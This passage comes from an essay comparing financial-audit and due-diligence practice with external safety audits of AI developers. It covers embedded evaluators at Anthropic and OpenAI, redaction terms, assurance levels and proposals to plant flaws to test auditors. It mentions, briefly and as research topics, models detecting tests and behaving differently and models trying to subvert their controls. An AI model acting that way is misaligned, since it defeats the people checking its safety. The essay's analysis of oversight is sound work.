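Inspection can also have side effects. According to *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, audit firms put more effort into an audit after inspectors found fault with it, and into other audits by the same partner or office. After a clean inspection, effort and the quality of the client's financial reporting fell. Aobdia and Petacchi report in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that large audit firms' checks on their own staff are often predictable,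 and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits the firm will check. Gujarat avoided this problem by choosing the plants at random and arriving unannounced. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an AI inspector might avoid it by checking every audit.

The inspectors' own statistics, which measure how often an auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion, are hard to interpret. For the four largest firms, the rate was 12% of inspected audits in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that their rate fell to 8% in 2025, while two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

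The large firms' audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient, and the deficiency rates alone can't show which. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the doubt because the rates fell faster as they approached zero, when one would expect progress to slow. Inspectors also pick most audits because they look risky, so the rates don't describe the average audit in any year. An official who oversaw licensed AI auditors would have the same trouble interpreting a falling number of deficiencies, unless someone occasionally repeated an audit from the beginning.

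The audit industry thinks deficiency rates exaggerate the problem. An article published by NACD, an association of company directors, cites an industry analysis of 4,668 inspections between 2009 and 2022. Inspectors judged 1,451 of the audits (31%) deficient, but only 37 (less than 1%) led to a serious correction of the client's accounts. The industry is right that an auditor with thin evidence may still reach the correct conclusion. But companies correct only the errors that somebody finds, so the number of audits that missed serious errors may be higher than 37.

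In AI, this kind of inspection would discourage assessors from softening their findings. It would do less to prevent tests that are too easy, because inspectors can only enforce existing standards.

### Sending two auditors to the same model

The bond study worked because two agencies had rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties. Company sales regularly produce similar pairs of reports. When Creed was sold, Deloitte examined it for the sellers and KPMG for the buyer. With a few hundred such pairs, a researcher could count the debts and doubtful customers that appeared in only one report. However, the reports are confidential, and a buyer's accountants often start from the seller's report. They also aren't neutral, because every problem they find helps their client negotiate a lower price.

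AI developers and governments could deliberately create better pairs of assessments. The developer would choose one assessor as usual, and a lottery would choose another from a list of qualified organisations. Both would get the same access, time and fee, and neither would see the other's work. The chosen assessor could hope for the developer's next contract, while the assigned one would know that the developer had no say in its future work. A cheaper version would use only one assessor per model, with a lottery deciding whether the developer chose it or it was assigned at random. But models differ greatly, so a difference in findings between chosen and assigned assessors might reflect the models more than the assessors.

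The small number of models is a problem even with pairs. If six developers each released four models a year, there would be 24 pairs. If chosen assessors gave false reassurance as often as Gujarat's hired auditors did, and assigned assessors did so as rarely as auditors in the new arrangement, we would expect about seven false reassurances from the chosen assessors and one from the assigned ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so a single year might be enough to detect it. Detecting an effect the size of the factory study's, 5.9 findings per audit against 6.5, would take about 140 pairs, or nearly six years of releases.

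They would also need to know which assessor was right. If the assigned one reported more flaws, it might be more candid, or it might be raising false alarms because it understood the model less well. The dispute about bond ratings has the same problem, but AI offers a way to resolve it. Before the audits, an independent team could plant known flaws in a copy of the model, for example by disabling a filter for one type of dangerous request. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In Gujarat, repeat measurements served the same purpose. Planting ten flaws in an AI model would probably cost less than commissioning a third full audit.

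Planted flaws would also let researchers measure how many flaws an assessor finds separately from how many of those it reports, if each assessor deposited its raw notes with a third party before writing its report. Suppose the assessor chosen by the developer found eight of the ten flaws but reported only six, while the assigned assessor found five and reported all five. The chosen assessor would be less candid, but its report would still disclose more flaws. If this pattern recurred, a government might do better to let developers keep choosing their assessors and require those assessors to publish everything they find. If the chosen assessors found eight flaws but reported only three, the case for assigning assessors would be much stronger.

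Assessors would probably behave better during such a test than they normally do. Late in the Gujarat experiment, audit firms that had recently had a plant re-measured seemed to report more accurately at plants that hired them directly, apparently because they realised someone might check there too. An AI assessor that knew about the second team would have the same reason to be careful, so the test would understate how much chosen and assigned assessors differ in ordinary work. This reaction would also make random pairing useful as a permanent safeguard. If an audit costs $3 million and a lottery sends a second assessor to one model in five, the average cost rises by $600,000 per model. The second assessor would need the same access as the first, but at present the developer can usually refuse it.

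## Who controls what auditors of AI companies see and publish?

METR audits AI companies without taking their money, so a developer that disliked one of its reports couldn't cut its funding. This makes it possible to study a developer's control over an audit separately from the fee. METR is funded by donations, plus a small income from advising the European AI Office. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

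The developer could still cut METR's access. METR also uses many free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use, for research, engineering and evaluations. With $71 million it could presumably buy a lot of these, but nobody sells access to an unreleased model or to a company's internal records.

Much less is public about who pays the other assessors. Anthropic names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. There seems to be no public statement of whether Anthropic pays either of them, or whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research for work that began in November. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but that wouldn't necessarily rule out a fee. A $3 million contract would be negligible to Accenture, whose revenue is tens of billions of dollars a year,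 but could pay for much of a small nonprofit's staff. Outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator meets Anthropic's criterion without knowing the amounts.

### How the terms changed

In 2025 developers largely decided what the public learned from outside tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported assessors' findings "where possible and relevant" in the system cards it publishes with each model, and OpenAI itself judged what was relevant. METR published its own reports, but some of its agreements required it to get the developer's approval first.

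For example, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its report on GPT-5: details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato said that the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight. That is a fair defence of a research report, but it would be a poor one if a developer later cited the report as proof that its model was safe.

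When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it found ways to show readers roughly what they were missing. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the redactions in the public version. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of the section on automated research, with an appendix on how they differed. METR wrote the second version to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to its report.

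METR published both versions, so readers can check what changed after the company commented. That is better evidence of candour than a promise that the comments changed nothing. When a company is for sale, the draft that its managers comment on normally stays private, so a bidder can't tell whether a paragraph about a departing customer was originally harsher.

In the pilot of February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI no longer had the right to approve the final text. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four and gave each company a courtesy draft a week before publication.

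The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved any non-public information for the report. The public report names four participants, but it would look the same if a fifth had joined, read an alarming private report about itself and withdrawn. This is the problem in Dye's model of disclosure, where outsiders can't distinguish someone with a bad report from someone who never had a report.

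METR also acknowledged that it made some decisions partly to maintain good working relationships with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. This is worrying because METR gives the relationship as a reason. A careful editor might cut such a claim anyway, but one who applied the same standard to flattering claims wouldn't need to mention the relationship. METR takes no fees from these companies, so its account suggests that dependence on access is enough to influence what an auditor publishes. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about the omissions only because METR disclosed them.

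### Working inside the company

By the autumn, assessors were asking for more than a right to publish. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is unreliable. First, some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally. Second, testing the model alone won't reveal the many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, a model may detect the test and behave differently.

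An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. This arrangement could in principle deal with all three. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting a team of these evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools. Both that article and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) report that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information. Under its transparency policy, METR may disclose that a company has redacted something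 and whether a finding depends significantly on the redacted material.

That right to comment is useful even though it doesn't reveal the missing evidence. If METR wrote that a company's monitoring was adequate, but added that this conclusion rested mostly on redacted data, a cautious reader would know to give it less weight. Under the pilot's terms, that note might have been missing.

OpenAI signed its agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff will study whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour by its models. They can see the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of earlier tests, and selected evaluations. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and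 Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves each staff member, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

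Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which are the ones for which embedding is most useful. The public could learn about a finding that OpenAI's tests missed deception in a released model, but if Transluce found this only in an internal model, it would go to OpenAI and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. The committee is a real safeguard because it is independent of OpenAI's executives and Transluce can take disputes to it directly, but reporting to it doesn't inform the public.

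Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the disclosure rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

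The attestation rule protects OpenAI against an employee who is mistaken or misunderstood, but it also gives the company control over evidence that is hard to get any other way. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team routinely ignores a certain alarm, there may be no document to prove it, and readers would learn very little from "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement."

Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress tests of training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. This gives it useful experience but also creates the familiarity that the accountants' guidelines warn about. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods, which could deal with an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company.

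The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's agreement is closest to the confidential form of due diligence.

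NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise but considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Set out by the five levers of control, the arrangements look like this:

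| | Choosing the assessor | Paying | Scope and access | Publication | What follows from a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies (early 2026) | METR ran it; each company chose to join | METR's donors | Negotiated; a company could leave silently | METR, without company approval, but companies could redact | The company decides |
| Anthropic and METR (October 2026) | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Employee-like access, granted by Anthropic | METR; no veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Anthropic decides |
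| OpenAI and Transluce (November 2026) | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | Selected models and records for six weeks | Transluce, subject to redactions and with nothing on internal-only models | OpenAI decides; a board committee gets the full report |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research (November 2026) | OpenAI | Not public | Agreed access for six people over four months | Apollo, subject to redactions and the attestation rule | OpenAI decides |
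| Government testing, where voluntary | The government | Taxpayers | The developer must agree to give access | The government, within any confidentiality terms it accepts | The developer decides whether to release |

Developers have given up more control over publication than over anything else in the table. They have given up very little control over whether they act on an audit's findings (the last column), and even a government tester usually has no power to make them act.

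### What the auditors then published

The bluntest published criticism came from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR had taken on the review before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so it worked under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it.

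Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for considering the overall risk low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. METR's best guess was also that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the alignment training and the safeguards, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

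This matters more for future models than for the ones under review. Models become more capable with each generation, so an argument that depends on their being weak will eventually fail, and METR thought the other supports couldn't yet replace it. A reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic could have truthfully written only that it agreed the risk was low.

Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic requested no redactions. After its comments on the text, they made minor changes to wording and clarity but say they changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can have an effect, because an auditor who knows about it may soften the first draft. The published text is harsh, however, so the veto probably had little effect here.

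The review is weaker on reliability, as METR acknowledges. METR did fairly light work, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and lacked the access its embedded staff have now. The internal version included examples of misbehaviour that the public version left out, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can check METR's reasoning against the public report, but they can't see the omitted examples to judge whether METR overreacted.

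METR's 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

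METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation used Anthropic's own index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

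Readers can see from those numbers, for example, that a different choice of method would almost remove the acceleration. The summary in AP (2026) says only that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It omits the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

But Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, which didn't include the numbers. According to METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and the redactions were aimed at information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

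METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The redactions therefore matter more than they would for a simple measurement. If the evidence had been a temperature, METR could have reported the number, and readers would have lost little by not seeing the thermometer. When the evidence is ambiguous, much of the conclusion depends on judgement, and experts who can't see the evidence can't tell whether they would have judged it differently.

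Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because evidence about what makes AI research faster is probably worth more to a competitor than almost anything else an auditor could publish. In Verrecchia's model of costly disclosure, a company may withhold information for this kind of reason even when it isn't hiding bad news. But the same evidence would be the most alarming to people who worry about the pace of AI development, so a company that wanted to hide bad news could give the same reason for the same redactions.

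A right to redact *any* non-public information also seems broader than the limited categories Anthropic described in October. The work began two months before that announcement, so earlier terms may explain the difference, but outsiders can't be sure without seeing the contracts.

Deep access let METR make a finding that no outsider could have made, by comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, and added that the company might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor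 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement sounded more confident than the private one, though it wasn't false. An accountant makes the same kind of comparison between a seller's brochure and its internal forecasts. METR published its disagreement about the warning threshold at the same time, so even under broad redaction rights it could tell the public where Anthropic's account was too reassuring.

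The two cases give some support to the worry that the public will see an auditor's overall verdict but not the evidence behind it, and little to the worry that auditors who depend on developers for access will hide the verdict itself. Deeper access can lead to more redaction, because an auditor who spends eleven weeks inside a company learns much more that the company doesn't want competitors to know than one who reads only a risk report.

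Before either document appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned about this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She thinks outside groups can usefully verify companies' safety practices, but worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing". An accountant can keep a client's invoices confidential partly because everyone already agrees on how to add them up. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could mark true or false. Until such methods exist, she wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can debate it and develop standards.

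### How much assurance this amounts to

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for describing how much confidence an audit can justify. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

1. A time-limited audit of a particular system. The auditor sees some non-public information but takes much of what the company says on trust.
2. A broader audit that also covers the company's practices, with deeper access and less reliance on the company's word.
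3. A further step in the same direction, with stronger evidence and closer scrutiny over a longer period.
4. Continuous verification, designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

The paper treats the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels depend partly on methods that nobody has developed yet.

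The October review of Anthropic's risk report belongs at level 1 because it relied on a single document written by the company. Most tests of a model shortly before release would also be level 1 at best. The November assessment was closer to level 2 because METR could compare Anthropic's claims with interviews and internal data, but it covered only one question, not the company's safety practices in general. METR's new access at Anthropic could support a full level 2 audit if the team's review is broad enough. The OpenAI pilots probably fall between levels 1 and 2, since they give teams more access to the company than ordinary testing does, but OpenAI decides what each team may see.

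None of this work comes near level 4. An embedded team can notice that two records disagree, but it would struggle to detect a record it had never been shown, because the company still decides which systems to open. There is no evidence that any of these developers has deceived its auditors, but a level 1 or 2 audit couldn't rule this out. A high assurance level also wouldn't guarantee that the public gets a full account, because an auditor could see everything and still have to leave much of it out of the published report.

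### Is METR a check on Anthropic?

When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, he compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't meaningfully independent, doesn't have enough staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

The first charge concerns social ties more than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges praises METR for saying so but thinks it understates the problem. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to an accountant's standard of independence, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.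 Gyges also thinks the proposal looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade real oversight.

The best reply to Gyges is to distinguish a check from a witness. A bank supervisor is a check because it can order a bank to change and the bank can't dismiss it. METR has no such power, so Gyges is right about the comparison with banks. A witness only has to see what happens and report it honestly to people who do have power, such as customers, legislators and courts. Gyges wrote in mid-September, before METR published either of its verdicts on Anthropic. METR has since called the company's case against misalignment far from adequate and disputed its public wording on acceleration. One would not expect such reports from an organisation that was protecting its friends.

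The reply doesn't fully answer the concern about social ties. Friends are more likely to share assumptions than to suppress findings. Two groups who have lunch together may agree about which dangers deserve attention and which are far-fetched, and a redaction log wouldn't show this. METR's conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose the conflicts that it can't remove, but it would find it difficult to disclose an assumption it hasn't noticed. An assessor from a different background might ask a question that neither group had considered.

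Staffing is also a serious objection. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks did roughly half a year of one person's work, all on a single question. Apollo's six people will do two years of one person's work over four months, also on one family of risks. Six permanent METR staff could examine more, but a frontier developer trains, tests and uses several models at once, so they will miss most of what happens there. That is tolerable if METR can choose unpredictably where to look, but much less so if Anthropic can work out where METR won't look.

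An auditor whose access the company can revoke is still useful as long as everyone notices when that happens. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a harsh report, newspapers would cover it and customers might ask why. This protection is weaker when access shrinks gradually, for example if the company answers requests more slowly or moves a sensitive project to a system the auditor can't see. There is no protection if the company can end the arrangement without anyone noticing. Gyges makes a good case that Anthropic's programme isn't a substitute for a regulator, but goes too far in treating it as a likely attempt to avoid one, because a legislator who wanted to regulate Anthropic would learn from METR's autumn reports.

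All of this evidence comes from when METR thought the risk was low. Anthropic could publish a harsh review of its methods and still release its models. Nobody knows what either organisation would do if METR concluded that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to use.

### What would settle the matter

Three kinds of evidence would show how much such audits deserve trust, and developers could supply all three without a new law.

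Companies and assessors could publish their contracts. Transluce's summary of its terms shows how much can be disclosed without harming security, but it doesn't show how the contract defines "non-public information", how much notice a company must give before it ends the work, or whether the assessor may speak freely afterwards. Publishing the contracts would also show whether METR's November assessment ran under broader redaction rights than Anthropic announced in October. If the contracts required both sides to announce an early termination, an assessment could not be cut short without the public knowing.

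Assessors could publish counts of redactions, sorted by whether the hidden evidence was reassuring or worrying. Readers would learn little from a total alone, since ten redactions might remove the names of ten computer systems or ten failure rates. Suppose an assessor relied on 40 pieces of evidence, half reassuring and half worrying, and the developer redacted 12. If six came from each half, commercial secrecy would be a natural explanation. But if ten of the 12 were worrying, chance would be a poor explanation, because random redaction would remove ten or more worrying pieces less than once in a hundred times. The developer might still be innocent, since evidence that AI is speeding up its research is both worrying and commercially valuable. It would have to explain the pattern, though, and the assessor could say whether the explanation was convincing. METR's table of what it could and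 couldn't discuss is already a step towards such a count.

Contracts and counts would not show whether the auditor could find a serious problem. Testing that requires planting flaws, which for this type of audit could go into the paperwork as well as into a model. An independent team could prepare a version of a risk report with ten errors, five detectable from the report itself, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the test results, and five detectable only from the underlying data, such as a miscopied failure rate. Reviewers who see only the report, as METR's did in October, could find at most five, while an embedded team could find all ten. If the embedded team found nine, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes would deserve a good deal of trust. If it found only five, it would have found no more than reviewers could have found from the report alone.

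## Who bears the cost of a bad finding when a company is sold?

When a company is sold, bargaining between the seller and the buyer mostly determines who pays for the faults an auditor finds. Suppose a family firm would sell for £100 million if its tax affairs were in order. Accountants hired by the seller discover that the firm may have underpaid its tax some years ago, and they think there is a 50% chance of a £6 million bill. The expected cost is £3 million, and the seller has five ways to deal with it.

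The seller can repair the fault by asking the tax authority to decide the matter before the sale. The seller then pays either £6 million or nothing, and the buyer gets a company without the problem. This is the best choice if acting early reduces the bill. For example, if £1 million of the bill is a penalty that the authority waives for firms that come forward, the seller's expected cost falls to £2.5 million.

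A bad finding can lower the price by £3 million. The seller then loses that amount for certain, while the buyer gains £3 million if the problem never leads to a bill and loses £3 million if it does.

The seller can keep the price at £100 million and give the buyer an indemnity, which is a promise to repay a specific loss pound for pound. The law firm RFB Legal explains that a buyer claiming under an indemnity doesn't have to prove that the seller broke a warranty or that the company's shares lost value. But the promise is worthless if the seller has spent the money by the time the bill arrives, so a cautious buyer might hold back £6 million of the price until the authority decides.

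The seller can disclose the problem and still try to sell at the full price. The sale contract will contain warranties, such as that the company has paid all its tax. Sellers limit their liability under these warranties by disclosing exceptions to them (Kingsley Napley, 2025), and the buyer generally can't claim for a fault that the seller has properly disclosed. One sentence about the disputed tax therefore moves the whole expected loss to the buyer. Most buyers would then ask for a price cut or an indemnity. But a buyer might still pay £100 million if it overlooked the sentence among hundreds of others, or if a rival bidder was ready to pay that much.

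Finally, the seller can say nothing and sign the warranty. Silence doesn't usually count as a misrepresentation under English law, as Budd sets out in a doctoral thesis on share sales, but a warranty is a statement, and this one may be false. If the bill arrives, the buyer can claim damages before the contract's deadline. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the buyer claims and wins, and that the seller then pays £2 million for both sides' legal fees on top of the £6 million.

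| What the seller does | Seller's expected loss | Buyer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Has the tax authority decide first | £3m | None |
| Cuts the price by £3m | £3m | None |
| Gives an indemnity | £3m | None |
| Discloses the problem and still gets £100m | None | £3m |
| Stays silent and signs the warranty | £2m (¼ × £8m) | £1.5m (¼ × £6m) |

Staying silent costs this seller £1 million less than disclosing the problem and cutting the price. Silence remains cheaper as long as the chance of a successful claim, if the bill comes, is below 75%. Short deadlines and low caps on damages reduce that chance, though recent contracts have been more favourable to buyers. In 601 European deals on which the law firm CMS advised in 2025, buyers had longer to make claims and low caps were less common, according to AmCham Ukraine's *CMS European M&A Study 2026*.

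The damages may also be smaller than the bill. Clifford Chance's *Warranty & Indemnity Insurance* (2025) says that the most common measure is the difference between what the company should have been worth and what it was worth when the seller broke the warranty. On the day of the sale, a company with an even chance of a £6 million bill was worth about £97 million, £3 million less than it should have been. If a court awarded only that £3 million, a seller who lost would pay £5 million including legal fees. Even if every bill led to a successful claim, the seller's expected loss would be £2.5 million, so staying silent would always be less expensive than cutting the price.

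For other faults, the same measure can produce much larger damages. HSF Kramer's *W&I insurance* points out that when buyers value a company at a multiple of its earnings, a false warranty can affect both the earnings and the multiple. If a seller hid the loss of a customer that added £1 million a year to earnings, a buyer who had paid ten times earnings could claim £10 million.

These sums overstate the benefit of staying silent. A seller who signs a warranty it knows to be false also risks a fraud claim, and a contractual cap on damages won't normally limit that claim. A confidential report in the seller's files would be the buyer's best evidence that the seller knew. Sellers also commonly give a general tax indemnity, so it is harder to profit from hiding a tax problem than from hiding, say, a customer's plan to leave.

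### Why insurance leaves out known faults

A buyer can insure itself against false warranties and claim from the insurer instead of pursuing the seller. According to Paul Hastings' *Insuring the Deal*, a policy for an operating business in Britain typically costs between 0.75% and 1.6% of the maximum payout, so £20 million of cover would cost between £150,000 and £320,000. The standard policy does not cover the buyer's first losses, up to 0.25% or 0.5% of the company's price, which is at most £500,000 for a £100 million firm.

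This insurance wouldn't cover the tax bill once the seller's accountants had reported it. Allens' *Exits making warranty and indemnity insurance work for your sale process* (2025) states that the policies cover only unknown risks and exclude whatever due diligence has identified. If the insurer covered the bill, it would have a 50% chance of paying £5.5 million after the first £500,000, or £2.75 million on average, for a premium of at most £320,000. If it raised the premium for everybody, buyers who knew of no faults would stop buying the policy.

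Some insurers will cover a known fault separately. Vanbridge (2024), an insurance broker, mentions tax policies and contingent liability policies. These make most sense when the possible bill is large but unlikely. A 2% chance of paying £6 million costs an insurer £120,000 on average, and many buyers would pay somewhat more than that to remove the risk. With a 50% chance, the premium would have to exceed £3 million, and the buyer might as well negotiate a price cut.

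Because of the exclusion, a buyer that learns of a problem before the sale can lose cover for it. In 2023, the food manufacturer Finsbury lost a claim against its insurers over its £20 million purchase of a gluten-free baker. The claim concerned price reductions and recipe changes made before the sale, according to Crown Office Chambers (2023), whose barristers acted for the insurers. DLA Piper (2023) reports that the court thought Finsbury would have paid the full price anyway, and concludes that a buyer's actual knowledge can defeat a claim.

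This gives both sides an interest in how an examiner words a finding. Walker Morris' *Warranty and indemnity (W&I) insurance* advises them to consider how a report describes the size and likelihood of a risk, because the description affects how others treat it. The advice is sensible, but it also gives a seller a reason to ask for "remote" instead of "possible" when commenting on the draft. Insurers can reduce this pressure by agreeing to treat the reports as undisclosed, which HSF Kramer says is sometimes available and can be worth the money.

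### Can the buyer sue the firm that wrote the report?

If the seller's examiner misses a fault, nobody discloses it or lowers the price to reflect it. The buyer may have a warranty claim against the seller. If not, the buyer will probably try to recover its loss from the examiner, and the High Court's *BDW Trading Ltd v Integral Geotechnique (Wales) Ltd* (2018) shows how hard that is. The case concerned land, but the seller had commissioned the report for bidders, as in the shared form of due diligence.

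In 2010, Bridgend County Borough Council in Wales wanted to sell a former residential education centre at Ogmore-by-Sea for housing. Its agent asked the consulting engineers Integral Geotechnique to examine the ground, and told them the eventual buyer was meant to rely on their report. The engineers quoted £2,555. Their standard terms gave outsiders no rights and capped their liability for contamination at £300,000.

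The engineers dug nine trial pits. Three contained soil that people had moved or added, with pieces of brick and concrete in it, but none showed any sign of asbestos. The report, finished in May 2012, said there was "very little risk" of contamination. It recommended inspecting the ground and taking samples every 25 metres once a developer had cleared the site. It didn't mention that rubble from demolished buildings might have left asbestos in the soil.

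BDW, part of the housebuilder Barratt, agreed in July 2013 to buy the site for £4.5 million. It knew the existing buildings contained asbestos, and its own contractor surveyed them before it signed, but it didn't check the grassed area. After the sale, its contractors found asbestos in the ground across much of the site. BDW put the clean-up cost at about £1.6 million, with another £400,000 in consequential costs.

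The engineers had said in a covering letter that the council could assign the report to the buyer, BDW, which would have given BDW the council's rights against them. BDW never took up the offer. One employee recorded that the council had already assigned the report, and nobody checked. BDW didn't show the technical documents to its solicitors. The judge found that the engineers would happily have signed a reliance letter, and that if anyone had brought up a cap on liability, the two firms would have agreed on £5 million.

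BDW therefore had to argue that the engineers owed it a duty of care without any contract. Its argument had some merit, because the engineers knew that bidders would read the report and BDW was one of their largest clients. But BDW had no legal document entitling it to hold the engineers responsible, and the judge held that the covering letter, together with a statement that the report was for the council's use, made it reasonably clear to a commercial buyer that it would need one.

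BDW lost partly because it had no reliance letter. With one, BDW could have sued, but it would probably still have lost. The judge criticised parts of the report but found that it wasn't negligent, although HSF Kramer describes it as negligently prepared. The pits had shown no asbestos, and the engineers had recommended more sampling before anyone treated their conclusion as final.

The judge also distinguished between advising someone who will develop a site and advising someone who is deciding whether to buy it. The council had commissioned the first kind. Warning bidders about their financial risk would have been against the council's interests, and BDW could have commissioned the second kind itself. This objection is weaker for a report on a company, because such a report usually covers what a typical buyer would ask for.

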